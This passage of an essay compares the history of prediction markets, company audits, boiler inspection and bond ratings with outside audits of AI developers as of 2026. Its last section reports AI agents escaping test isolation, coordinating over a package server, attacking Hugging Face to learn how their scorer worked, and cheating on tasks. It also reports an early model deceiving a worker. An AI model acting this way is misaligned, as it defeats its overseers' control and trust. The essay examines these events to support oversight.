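Hanson blames gambling law for the long delay, and the American record gives his view considerable support. Under the $500 limit, even 10,000 traders could have put no more than $5 million into the Iowa markets, and a company could not build a business on a no-action letter. After Kalshi won in court, the industry grew rapidly. Kalshi told the Supreme Court in December 2026 that the industry was trading contracts with a face value of billions of dollars a day. According to Raymond, a recent funding round had valued Kalshi at $40 billion.

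Britain clearly doesn't fit this explanation well. Bookmakers there have taken legal bets on politics since the 1960s, and the betting exchange Betfair has offered something close to a prediction market since 2000. Large elections draw a lot of money. People traded more than £100 million on the 2016 Brexit referendum, and the odds on polling day implied that Remain had an over 80 percent chance of winning. Yet political betting remained minor compared with sports betting, and markets on inflation, science or government policy hardly developed.

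In *Why Prediction Markets Aren't Popular*, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish (2024) attribute this to a lack of natural customers. Savers buy shares because companies tend to grow, but traders in a prediction market can gain only what other traders lose, minus fees. Gamblers prefer quick results, so a contract on carbon emissions in 2035 has little appeal for them. Skilled traders hope to profit from trading against savers and gamblers, so they have little reason to take part if both groups are absent.

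A defender of Hanson's view could reply that Britain legalised these markets only as gambling. A pension fund or an airline doesn't usually manage its risks through a bookmaker, so the customers who would care most about inflation or policy may never have had a suitable place to trade. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why few companies kept their own internal markets going for long, since they could run them with prizes or play money and had little to fear from gambling law. Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and a third company, and found that the markets' forecasts had as much as 25 percent less squared error than those of experts. Managers may not want a public forecast that contradicts their own, much as the large onion dealers did not want a public price.

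Wall Street's election betting also fits neither explanation neatly. It was large in 1916 although it was often illegal, so the law on paper did not prevent it. There was certainly demand, but it was for one exciting event every four years.

The growth since 2024 suggests that gambling law kept prediction markets small in the United States, and that once the law relaxed, weak demand for other contracts kept most trading on sport. When Americans could legally trade contracts on almost anything, over nine tenths of Kalshi's trades were on sport. Non-sports trading is still probably much larger than anything that existed before. At only a twentieth of $1 billion in daily trading, it would come to $50 million a day, ten times what 10,000 Iowa traders could have invested in total.

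### Whether sport helped

Sports contracts brought Kalshi customers and revenue, and gave the federal government a reason to defend it. They may also pay for markets that could not support themselves, as Gallup's market research paid for his public polls. A person who opens an account to bet on football can easily trade on the next inflation figure too.

But sports contracts also gave the states a reason to act. Kalshi had been selling election contracts for five months when Nevada sent its first letter in March 2025, only after the company had moved into sports. Nevada demanded that Kalshi stop offering both kinds of contract. Election contracts, whose forecasts have the best claim to public value, are now at risk in a dispute that is mostly about sports.

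The Chicago Board of Trade protected itself by fighting the bucket shops, and it won the *Christie* case partly because the Supreme Court accepted that its own trades had a serious commercial purpose. Kalshi would find it harder to distinguish itself from bookmakers, because it offers contracts that resemble sports bets on the same exchange that produces economic forecasts. On the evidence so far, sports contracts made prediction markets popular and politically powerful, but put their legal acceptance at greater risk than election contracts alone would have.

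Trading on inside information could also damage trust. An official who trades on a secret makes the price more accurate but cheats the people on the other side of the trade. In December 2026, jury selection began in a case over prediction-market trades connected with Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, according to Gouker.

### The five dates

| | Event contracts, United States |
|---|---|
| First operation | 1988, the Iowa markets (1868 for organised election betting) |
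| Demonstrated usefulness | 2008, the comparison with 964 polls, though disputed |
| Legal recognition | 2024 for election contracts under federal law; open for sports and under state law |
| Official reliance | Open |
| Social acceptance | Open |

Election contracts won legal recognition 16 years after they became useful. The no-action letters of 1992 and 1993 do not count as recognition, because the CFTC's staff said only that they would not recommend enforcement action against the Iowa Electronic Markets. The Federal Reserve has published a study of Kalshi's forecasts, but that does not count as official reliance, because testing a forecast is different from basing a decision on it.

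The lag would be a hundred years if usefulness were dated from 1924, by which time people on Wall Street liked to say that the betting odds were never wrong. But those people made money from the bets, and Rhode and Strumpf did not publish their count of the results until 2004.

The 2024 date is also less secure than the others in the table. It depends on one district court's reading of a federal statute, and Nevada is still trying to stop Kalshi's election contracts under state law. If the Supreme Court sides with the states in a decision broad enough to cover elections, the 2024 ruling will have begun only a short period of acceptance.

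## Company audits, safety inspection and bond ratings

Nobody mistook company audits, boiler inspection or bond ratings for bets, so they avoided the trouble with gambling law that prediction markets still have. They took decades to work well anyway, so something other than gambling law must have delayed them. They are the closest precedents for outside audits of AI developers, because in each case an outsider judges a company or a machine for people who cannot check it themselves.

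Governments often required these examinations before anyone had shown that they worked. The first law was usually weak, and making it effective took much longer than passing it.

### Britain's first compulsory audit

In the early 1840s a parliamentary committee under William Gladstone investigated fraudulent companies and concluded that regular audits would expose them. The Joint Stock Companies Act 1844 made companies much easier to form but required each to appoint auditors. Directors had to give the auditors the accounts at least 28 days before the shareholders' meeting, and the auditors had 14 days to confirm them or explain why they would not. The company then had to send the balance sheet and the auditors' report to every shareholder and file copies at a public registry. *Development of the statutory financial audit*, a paper from an official British inquiry into the audit market, describes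 these duties as broadly similar to modern ones.

But the Act did not require auditors to understand accounts or be independent of the directors. Shareholders formally chose at least one auditor, but directors strongly influenced their votes. In 1849 a witness told a committee on railway audits that directors generally selected their own auditors. *The Problematical Nature of Auditor Independence* (Edwards and West, 2021) quotes another witness, a former railway chairman, who thought that having no audit at all was better than having one that depended on the directors.

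In 1855 Earl Grey proposed that the officials who audited the government's accounts should appoint company auditors. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Lord Campbell supported him and called an audit by the directors' appointees "a delusion and a snare". Ministers replied that Grey's plan would cost more and make the government indirectly responsible for the audits. Grey withdrew the proposal after they promised to consider it.

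The next year Robert Lowe, the minister in charge, proposed repealing the 1844 Act. In his speech, recorded in Hansard, he cited the registrar of companies, who thought the returns companies filed were worthless. Promoters had to collect shareholders' signatures before they could register a company, and some bought them for a shilling or a pint of beer. Lowe argued that such rules burdened honest companies, while swindlers evaded them and gained respectability from government registration. Parliament agreed, and from 1856 companies could choose whether to have an audit.

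### Did the first mandate fail for want of auditors?

Trained accountants were scarce. Trade directories listed 44 in London in 1820 and 160 in 1843 (Boys, 2011, *A Study of Practising Accountants Listed in London Trade Directories*). These figures come from different directories, and Boys warns against comparing them closely. England had no chartered body of accountants until 1880. Companies often appointed ordinary shareholders as auditors. The *Companies Clauses Consolidation Act, 1845* (Irish Statute Book), which supplied standard rules for railways and similar companies, required every auditor to own at least one share.

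But companies that wanted a professional accountant could hire one. In 1850 the Aberdeen Railway told its shareholders that most railway companies were starting to use professional accountants to check their books throughout the year. A large railway could buy this service for about £300, when the average yearly wage was under £50.

Amateurs could also audit companies when shareholders cared about the result. Maltby and Chandler, in *Auditing*, describe the Lancashire cotton mills of the late nineteenth century, which used amateur auditors. Each shareholder had one vote, and shareholders met every quarter to discuss detailed accounts. Professionals replaced the amateurs only after groups of financiers had bought control of the mills.

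The shortage of accountants therefore weakened the 1844 Act but probably did not doom it. A bigger problem was that directors could choose a friendly auditor and nobody checked the quality of his work. The Act also had a loophole unrelated to audits, which let companies register provisionally and advertise themselves as if the state had approved them, and some never completed the process. Lowe dwelt on such failures in his speech, and his belief in free trade would have made him suspicious of the Act even if its audits had been good.

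### A bank failure and the return of compulsion

In June 1878 the City of Glasgow Bank reported that its assets exceeded its debts by about £1.5 million. In October it ran out of money, and outside accountants found that its debts exceeded its assets by £5.2 million. *Desperate adventurers and men of straw*, by Button, Knott and colleagues, explains that the managers had falsified the accounts. Four borrowers owed three quarters of the money the bank had lent, and the values in the bank's ledger for their collateral seemed to have come from the borrowers themselves.

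The bank's shareholders had unlimited liability, so they had to cover the shortfall. The liquidators first demanded £500 per share, more than four times a teacher's yearly earnings, and then another £2,250. Other banks hired outside auditors to reassure their own shareholders, and the Companies Act 1879 made such audits compulsory for banks.

Most other large companies had already adopted professional audits without being legally required to. In 1886, of the 943 companies on British stock exchanges whose auditors are known, 77 percent used professional accountants. The Companies Act 1900 made audits compulsory for companies in general and barred directors and officers from acting as auditors. Auditors did not need any qualification until 1947.

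By 1900 the courts had also limited what an audit had to achieve. In the *Kingston Cotton Mill* case of 1896, a manager had overstated the mill's stock and the auditors had believed him. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", and the Court of Appeal held that the auditors were not liable because counting the stock was not part of an auditor's duty.

### American audits and their three gaps

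American companies also bought audits before the law required them. Edwards and West report that certified public accountants audited 82 percent of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926 and 94 percent by 1934. The Securities Act of 1933 made audits compulsory for companies selling new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which could require annual audited accounts from listed companies.

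At a Senate hearing in 1933, Alben Barkley asked Arthur Carter, the head of New York's society of accountants, who audited the auditors. "Our conscience," Carter replied. Congress did not create an independent board to inspect the auditors of public companies until 2002, when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

A more immediate problem was who could sue over a bad audit. The accounting firm Touche, Niven had certified that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1 million when it was insolvent. Someone at Stern had added over $700,000 of invented sales to the books. Touche supplied 32 copies of the certified balance sheet, knowing Stern would show them to lenders. Ultramares, a finance company, relied on one when it lent to Stern, and lost its money.

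In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that Ultramares, a lender, could not sue Touche for negligence because it was not Touche's client. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Lenders could still sue for fraud, which included certifying accounts without really believing they were right. Cardozo's concern was reasonable, since one mistake in a widely used report could bankrupt an auditor. But the rule left careless auditors with little to fear from the people who relied on them most. The Securities Act of 1933 partly reversed it by letting buyers of newly issued securities sue the auditor, who had to prove that he had investigated properly to avoid liability.

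Unlike the nineteenth-century credit agencies, which merchants sued for being too harsh, an auditor is more likely to be sued for being too lenient.

The second gap was in what auditors checked. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its president, Philip Musica, was a convicted swindler using a false name. He and his brothers had invented warehouses full of drugs and customers who owed money for them. The auditors, Price Waterhouse, had examined the paperwork but not visited the warehouses or written to the customers, and the profession's standards did not require them to. In 1939 the American Institute of Accountants made both checks standard practice, 43 years after the English court had excused auditors from counting stock.

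The last gap was oversight of the auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects samples of their work and can fine or ban them. It inspects the largest firms every year. Fees from listed companies and brokers pay for most of its budget, so it does not depend on money from the firms it inspects. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal.

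### Steamboats, 1838 and 1852

The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat occurred in 1816, and Congress took 22 years to respond. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) attributes the difficulty of passing a law to opposition from boat owners, disagreement about why boilers exploded, and doubts that Congress had the power to interfere with private property. In 1838 the *Moselle* blew up with more than 300 passengers aboard, and 117 of them survived, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress passed its first steamboat safety law that July.

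The law required federal judges to appoint skilled inspectors. Congress barred anyone with a stake in making engines or boilers from serving, a clearer rule on independence than Britain had for auditors six years later. But inspectors had no fixed standard for a safe boiler, and each boat's owner paid the inspector's fee.

Seven steamboat explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the 1852 law, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The law limited steam pressure, required pressure tests with water and made engineers and pilots get licences. Under the law, the President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who oversaw local inspectors in each district, as Mystic Seaport's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* describes. A passenger steamboat could not get its papers until it met the rules.

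*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* uses figures for explosions, deaths and river traffic to test the steamboat laws of 1838 and 1852. It finds that the 1852 law sharply reduced explosions at first, while the 1838 law did not. It also finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and suggests that government research on boilers may have helped more than the rules did. The fall in explosions after 1852 is still good evidence that the stronger inspections worked, but the law probably deserves less credit than a simple before-and-after count suggests.

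Even the stronger system did not prevent the worst maritime disaster in American history, the 1865 explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* on the Mississippi, which killed over 1,800 people.

### The insurer that paid for inspection

The steamboat laws did not cover factory boilers. According to Carrier Management (2023), a boiler was exploding in the United States about once every four days when a group of businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, looked for a remedy. In 1866 they founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected customers' boilers and paid for the damage if one exploded anyway. Munich Re, which now owns the company, says the founders saw insurance as a reason for factories to accept inspection and as a guarantee that the inspection was good.

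The idea came from England, where boiler owners in Manchester formed an association in 1855 that offered inspection but no insurance. A company that combined the two followed in 1859. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, Hartford in its early years charged the owner of a plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover 1 percent, or $40 a year, and up to $60 if the boilers ran at higher pressure.

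By about 1916 inspection took roughly half of what customers paid. On that share, inspecting the two-boiler plant would cost $20 a year. The inspection pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a $4,000 loss by half a percentage point, because

0.005 × $4,000 = $20.

An insurer that saves $20 by skimping on inspection then pays for the damage from the extra explosions. This gives it a reason to be careful that an inspector paid only a fee does not have.

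The business was small at first. In one February, according to an early monthly report summarised in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, its inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them from the inside. From 1906 to 1915 they found 1,685,920 defects and classed 184,240, or 11 percent, as dangerous. In 1915 alone they found 40 boilers that had no pressure gauge.

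Nobody knows how many explosions these inspections prevented. Average premiums had fallen below 1 percent of the sum insured by 1913, which could reflect lower risk or more competition. Hartford had no American competitors for 17 years, but had a dozen by about 1916.

Private insurance also left out everyone who did not buy it. Around 1900 the United States had roughly one boiler explosion a day, about four times the rate of 1866, though it also had far more boilers. Early policies covered only property, so insurers paid nothing for workers' deaths. Later policies covered deaths and injuries too, partly because states had made employers pay for them.

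### Brockton and the boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and the building burned down, killing 58 people and causing about $250,000 of damage. After another shoe factory explosion in the state in 1906, Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907. The board decided how manufacturers had to build boilers and how inspectors had to check them.

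Other states began writing rules, and a boiler that was legal in one state might be illegal in the next, so manufacturers had reason to want a single standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers appointed a committee in 1911 and published its first boiler code, dated 1914, in early 1915. The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted it, but it saved legislators from settling technical questions themselves. The engineers could also revise it without waiting for a new law.

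Fire insurers built a similar institution for electrical goods. They sent the engineer William Merrill to check the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, and in 1894 he opened a small testing laboratory in the city with their support. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL. Manufacturers paid UL to test their products against published standards, and products that passed could carry its label. UL also inspected the factories afterwards, since a manufacturer might submit a good sample and sell something worse. Insurers and city inspectors relied on the label long before the federal government did. In 1971 federal workplace safety rules began requiring some equipment to have approval from UL or one rival laboratory, and in 1988 an accreditation system opened the market to other laboratories.

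### Bond ratings

A bond rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA usually the top grade. John Moody published the first ratings in 1909, mostly of railroad bonds, and sold them to investors in manuals. Three other firms had followed by 1924, according to the Mercatus Center. The business stayed small. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021) cites a finding that Moody's never employed more than four people between 1920 and 1935.

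Courts were among the first to give ratings public standing. In a series of early twentieth-century cases, they treated the use of ratings as a sign of good business judgement. Bank regulators went further in the 1930s. In 1936, after several milder rules, the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, forbade banks to buy bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, even if a bank had studied a bond carefully and disagreed.

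No one published a thorough test of bond ratings until 1958, when the economist W. Braddock Hickman compared them with the default records of large American corporate bonds between 1900 and 1943. About 6 percent of the bonds in the top grade had defaulted, compared with 42 percent in the lowest group. The regulators had been right that ratings contained useful information, but they had relied on ratings for 22 years without this evidence.

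In 1975 the SEC used ratings in its rule on how much capital a securities firm must hold. The rule requires a firm to discount the value of the bonds it owns, with a smaller discount for highly rated ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010) explains. If the discount were 7 percent for highly rated bonds and 30 percent for others, $10 million of bonds would count as $9.3 million if they were highly rated and $7 million if they were not. To stop firms from using a fake agency that gave everything a high grade, the SEC accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It named Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch but published no criteria for recognizing other agencies.

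*Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* shows that SEC staff had privately worried about whether the ratings were reliable. Scholars disagree about how much the 1975 rule mattered. Frank Partnoy argues that official status protected the three agencies from competition, so they could profit even as their ratings became less informative. Richard Sylla considers the rule a minor detail and thinks critics undervalue the work of the agencies' analysts. Later events support Partnoy's view, although they do not show that the rule was the main cause. Moody's eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, and investors who had to hold highly rated bonds could not easily stop using the agencies that had misled them.

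Congress first provided for supervision of rating agencies in the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, after what the economist Lawrence J. White calls 31 years of "haphazard" regulation. The Act required the SEC to publish its criteria and allowed it to inspect the agencies, but it came too late to prevent the bad mortgage ratings. In 2010 Congress created an office at the SEC to supervise the agencies and told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

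### When the client pays

Companies pay their auditors, and since the 1970s most borrowers have paid for their own bond ratings. These companies and borrowers are therefore paying for a judgement that may hurt them, and they can usually switch to another auditor or rating agency.

The usual defence of this arrangement is that auditors need a good reputation. Maltby and Chandler describe an influential argument by Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman, who point out that companies bought audits for centuries before any law required them. Investors pay more for shares in a company they trust, so managers gain from hiring an auditor known for honesty, and the auditor gains from protecting that reputation.

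An invented example shows when the risk of scandal can fail to keep an auditor honest. An audit firm earns $500,000 a year from a client and finds a doubtful item in the client's accounts. If the firm objects, it will lose the client and ten years of fees, or $5 million. If it stays silent, there is a 2 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $100 million, an expected loss of $2 million. Silence is cheaper unless the chance of a scandal is above 5 percent. The partner in charge of the account may be even more tempted to stay silent, since his income depends on that client while the whole firm shares the damage to its reputation.

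Victorian directors also used auditors to catch dishonest clerks and advise managers. Edwards and West studied 69 companies that had year-round audits and found that the auditors spent much of their time on these tasks. Directors often welcomed the audits for that reason, but were less keen on scrutiny of themselves. The directors of the Great Ship Company, for example, agreed to such an audit and then refused to hand over the books.

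The simplest remedy is to limit other business between auditors and their clients. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned audit firms from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and required a committee of independent directors to choose the auditor. This removes one temptation to go easy on a client, but the company still pays for the audit.

Another way to fund this work is to charge the people who rely on the result. Rating agencies did this for sixty years, until cheap photocopying let investors read their manuals without buying them (Financial History, 2015). Charging readers also keeps the result from everyone who has not paid, so it suits information the public needs poorly.

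Earl Grey's idea of letting a public body choose the examiner has better evidence behind it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit on particles in smoke when 59 percent did. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and two colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in which the regulator assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it cannot show whether central payment alone would have been enough. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a board assign rating agencies to complex securities in a similar way, but the final law only ordered a study, and the SEC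 never adopted the plan.

In testimony to the Senate in 2009, White proposed that regulators instead stop relying on bond ratings, so that agencies would have to earn investors' trust again. That suits professional bond investors, who can do their own research, but would not have helped steamboat passengers, who could not.

Insurance comes closest to removing the conflict of interest, because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. It works best when accidents are frequent enough to price and small enough for an insurer to cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas for AI. It calls for new ways to pay auditors and a body like the PCAOB to oversee them.

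### The five dates

| | Company audits, Britain | Company audits, United States | Boiler inspection, United States | Bond ratings, United States | UL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 1844, with scattered earlier audits | About 1890 | 1838 for steamboats, 1866 for factories | 1909 | 1894 |
| Demonstrated usefulness | 1878, the Glasgow accountants' report | 1878, on British evidence | About 1855, after steamboat explosions fell | 1958, Hickman's default figures | No clear date |
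| Legal recognition | 1844 | 1933 | 1838 | Never illegal; accepted by courts before 1936 | Never illegal |
| Official reliance | 1844, lost in 1856; 1879 for banks, 1900 for most companies | 1933 | 1838 for steamboats, 1907 for factories in Massachusetts | 1936 | 1971, federal |
| Social acceptance | About 1890 | About 1930 | About 1920 | About 1930, weaker since 2008 | About 1920 |

The Glasgow report provides the best date for when British audits proved useful, because outside accountants and the bank's own managers valued the same bank a few months apart and their figures differed by £6.7 million. The dates for social acceptance are rough guesses based on how many companies used each service.

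Several lags to official reliance are negative, meaning that official reliance came first. The lag was −34 years for British audits, −17 for steamboat inspection and −22 for bond ratings. Britain later reversed its reliance on audits for 23 years for banks and 44 for most other companies. The lag for factory boilers was 52 years, because Massachusetts acted in 1907 on a method that had worked on steamboats since the 1850s. The lag for American company audits was 55 years, although most large companies were already having audits voluntarily by then.

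For institutions that governments required early, the time from the first requirement to a repair of its main weakness is more informative.

| | First requirement | Main repair | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat inspection | 1838 | 1852, fixed standards and supervised inspectors | 14 |
| British company audits | 1844 | 1900, a general rule that excluded directors and officers | 56 |
| American company audits | 1933 | 2002, inspection of auditors | 69 |
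| Bond ratings | 1936 | 2006, supervision of agencies | 70 |

Which reform counts as the repair is partly a matter of judgement. If the British repair is dated from 1947, when auditors first had to be qualified, it took 103 years. Steamboat inspection still improved much faster than audits or ratings, probably because everyone could see when a boiler that had passed inspection blew up, whereas a bad audit or rating could go unnoticed for years.

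## Outside audits of AI developers up to December 2026

Outsiders have been examining frontier developers' models since 2022, but most of this work has been much narrower than a full third-party audit of the company. Suppose a company says its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon. In a model test, outsiders ask the model hundreds of dangerous questions and record its answers. In a review of the company's claims, they read its internal evidence and judge whether it supports the statement. In a full audit, they also check that customers get the same model the company tested, that staff followed the company's own rules when they released it, and that the company isn't running a riskier model internally.

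Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders need this wider view because they can assess one model correctly and still be wrong about the company. A developer runs many versions of its models at once, and the best-known one may also be the best behaved. A finding can go out of date within days if the company connects the model to a new tool. Safeguards on the public product do not help if a thief copies the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and runs the model without those safeguards.

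### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. The costs and dates are the paper's own rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal documents | Other systems, and anything the company conceals | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
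| AAL-2 | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Problems in areas they did not sample, and skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model, decision and record | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The same, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

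At AAL-1, auditors mostly rely on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they check the company's claims, for example by repeating some of its tests. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and the paper suggests it might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China. For now, the paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies.

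Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary customers. They worked under confidential contracts and examined a model once, and companies sometimes did not name them. The paper also counts one 2025 review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest level, which is not quite consistent with that finding. The sensible reading is that a few audits existed at the lowest level and none above it. Several co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from demand for audits, but their description of current practice does not flatter those organisations.

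### From GPT-4 to government testers

In August 2022 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began recruiting outside experts to look for dangers in its unreleased GPT-4 model. It also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. It could not, but in one trial it persuaded a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. The testers could not train the model further for these tasks and did not test the version that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI used some of the experts' findings in safety training, but did not report that the nonprofit's results changed the release.

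Governments became involved in November 2023, when Britain announced an AI Safety Institute and several leading companies agreed to let governments test models before release. The American institute signed access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in August 2024. Both institutes then tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American team used publicly known methods and got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The institutes published their findings about a month after the model went on sale.

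The best evidence that outside tests are useful comes from 2025. The American institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that misled the model could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers, who had versions of OpenAI's models without safeguards, reported more than a dozen ways around its protections against biological misuse, and the company changed some of those protections. This account comes from OpenAI itself, and companies have less reason to publicise findings they ignored.

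METR's work that year was closer to an audit. Anthropic had written a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotaging the company's work. METR reviewed the argument with access to material left out of the public version. It agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning, and Anthropic let it publish the criticism. Brundage and colleagues count this review as AAL-1.

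### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working on its own, was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet. Agents bypassed both restrictions through a server that supplied software packages. About 1,200 of them used the server as a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

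OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the research group Redwood, work in its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning. Many agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out the answers by cheating but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they got the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports this explanation. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

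OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. This sample would miss agents that used the message board but took no part in the attack. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts, covering nearly every agent that had used the board.

But OpenAI also decided what the investigation covered, and it excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later takeover of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the company's planned repairs. So METR could explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had been careless. This gap was important because, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about it. An auditor of the whole company would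 have investigated why that information had not reached them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stood by its conclusions but disclosed that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about wording and redaction. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes.

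Another weakness, unrelated to the terms, was METR's reliance on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse most of the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The model made mistakes and sometimes described the agents' behaviour too charitably, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

OpenAI restricted access to the weights of the main model involved and tightened its safeguards. It also suspended some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI announced the pause eight days before METR published its report. METR had already given OpenAI private reports by then, so METR may have had some influence, but the company's own security investigation probably mattered more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent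 root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wanted outsiders to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

### What the law requires

Illinois is the only American state that requires audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, covers companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From 1 January 2028, each company must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor needs proven expertise in frontier AI safety and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explaining every failure. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and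 send the report to the state.

The rules on auditor independence and access are stronger than those in many early audit laws. Auditors must have no financial conflicts of interest, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions detailed screening for such conflicts. Companies must give auditors whatever they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the companies publish, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

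The standard is weaker because each developer writes its own safety framework and chooses the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. A company could pass the audit by following an undemanding plan. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A developer that skips its first audit faces a fine of at most $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit, and at most $3 million for each later violation.

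| | Outside audit | In force | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not required | January 2026 | $1 million |
| New York | Not required | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | Yearly | January 2027, audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| European Union | The Commission can examine models itself | Powers since August 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
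| White House accord | Promised | Voluntary | None |

Advocates also wanted California and New York to require audits, but both states dropped the requirement from their laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Both states instead make companies publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence before setting stricter rules, but says the state needs a stronger system for evaluating AI.

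The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and restrict its sale. These powers are closer to government inspection than to private auditing. A voluntary code of practice under the EU's AI Act also asks companies to use outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model resembles one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Commission may soon make its first serious use of its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from tests.

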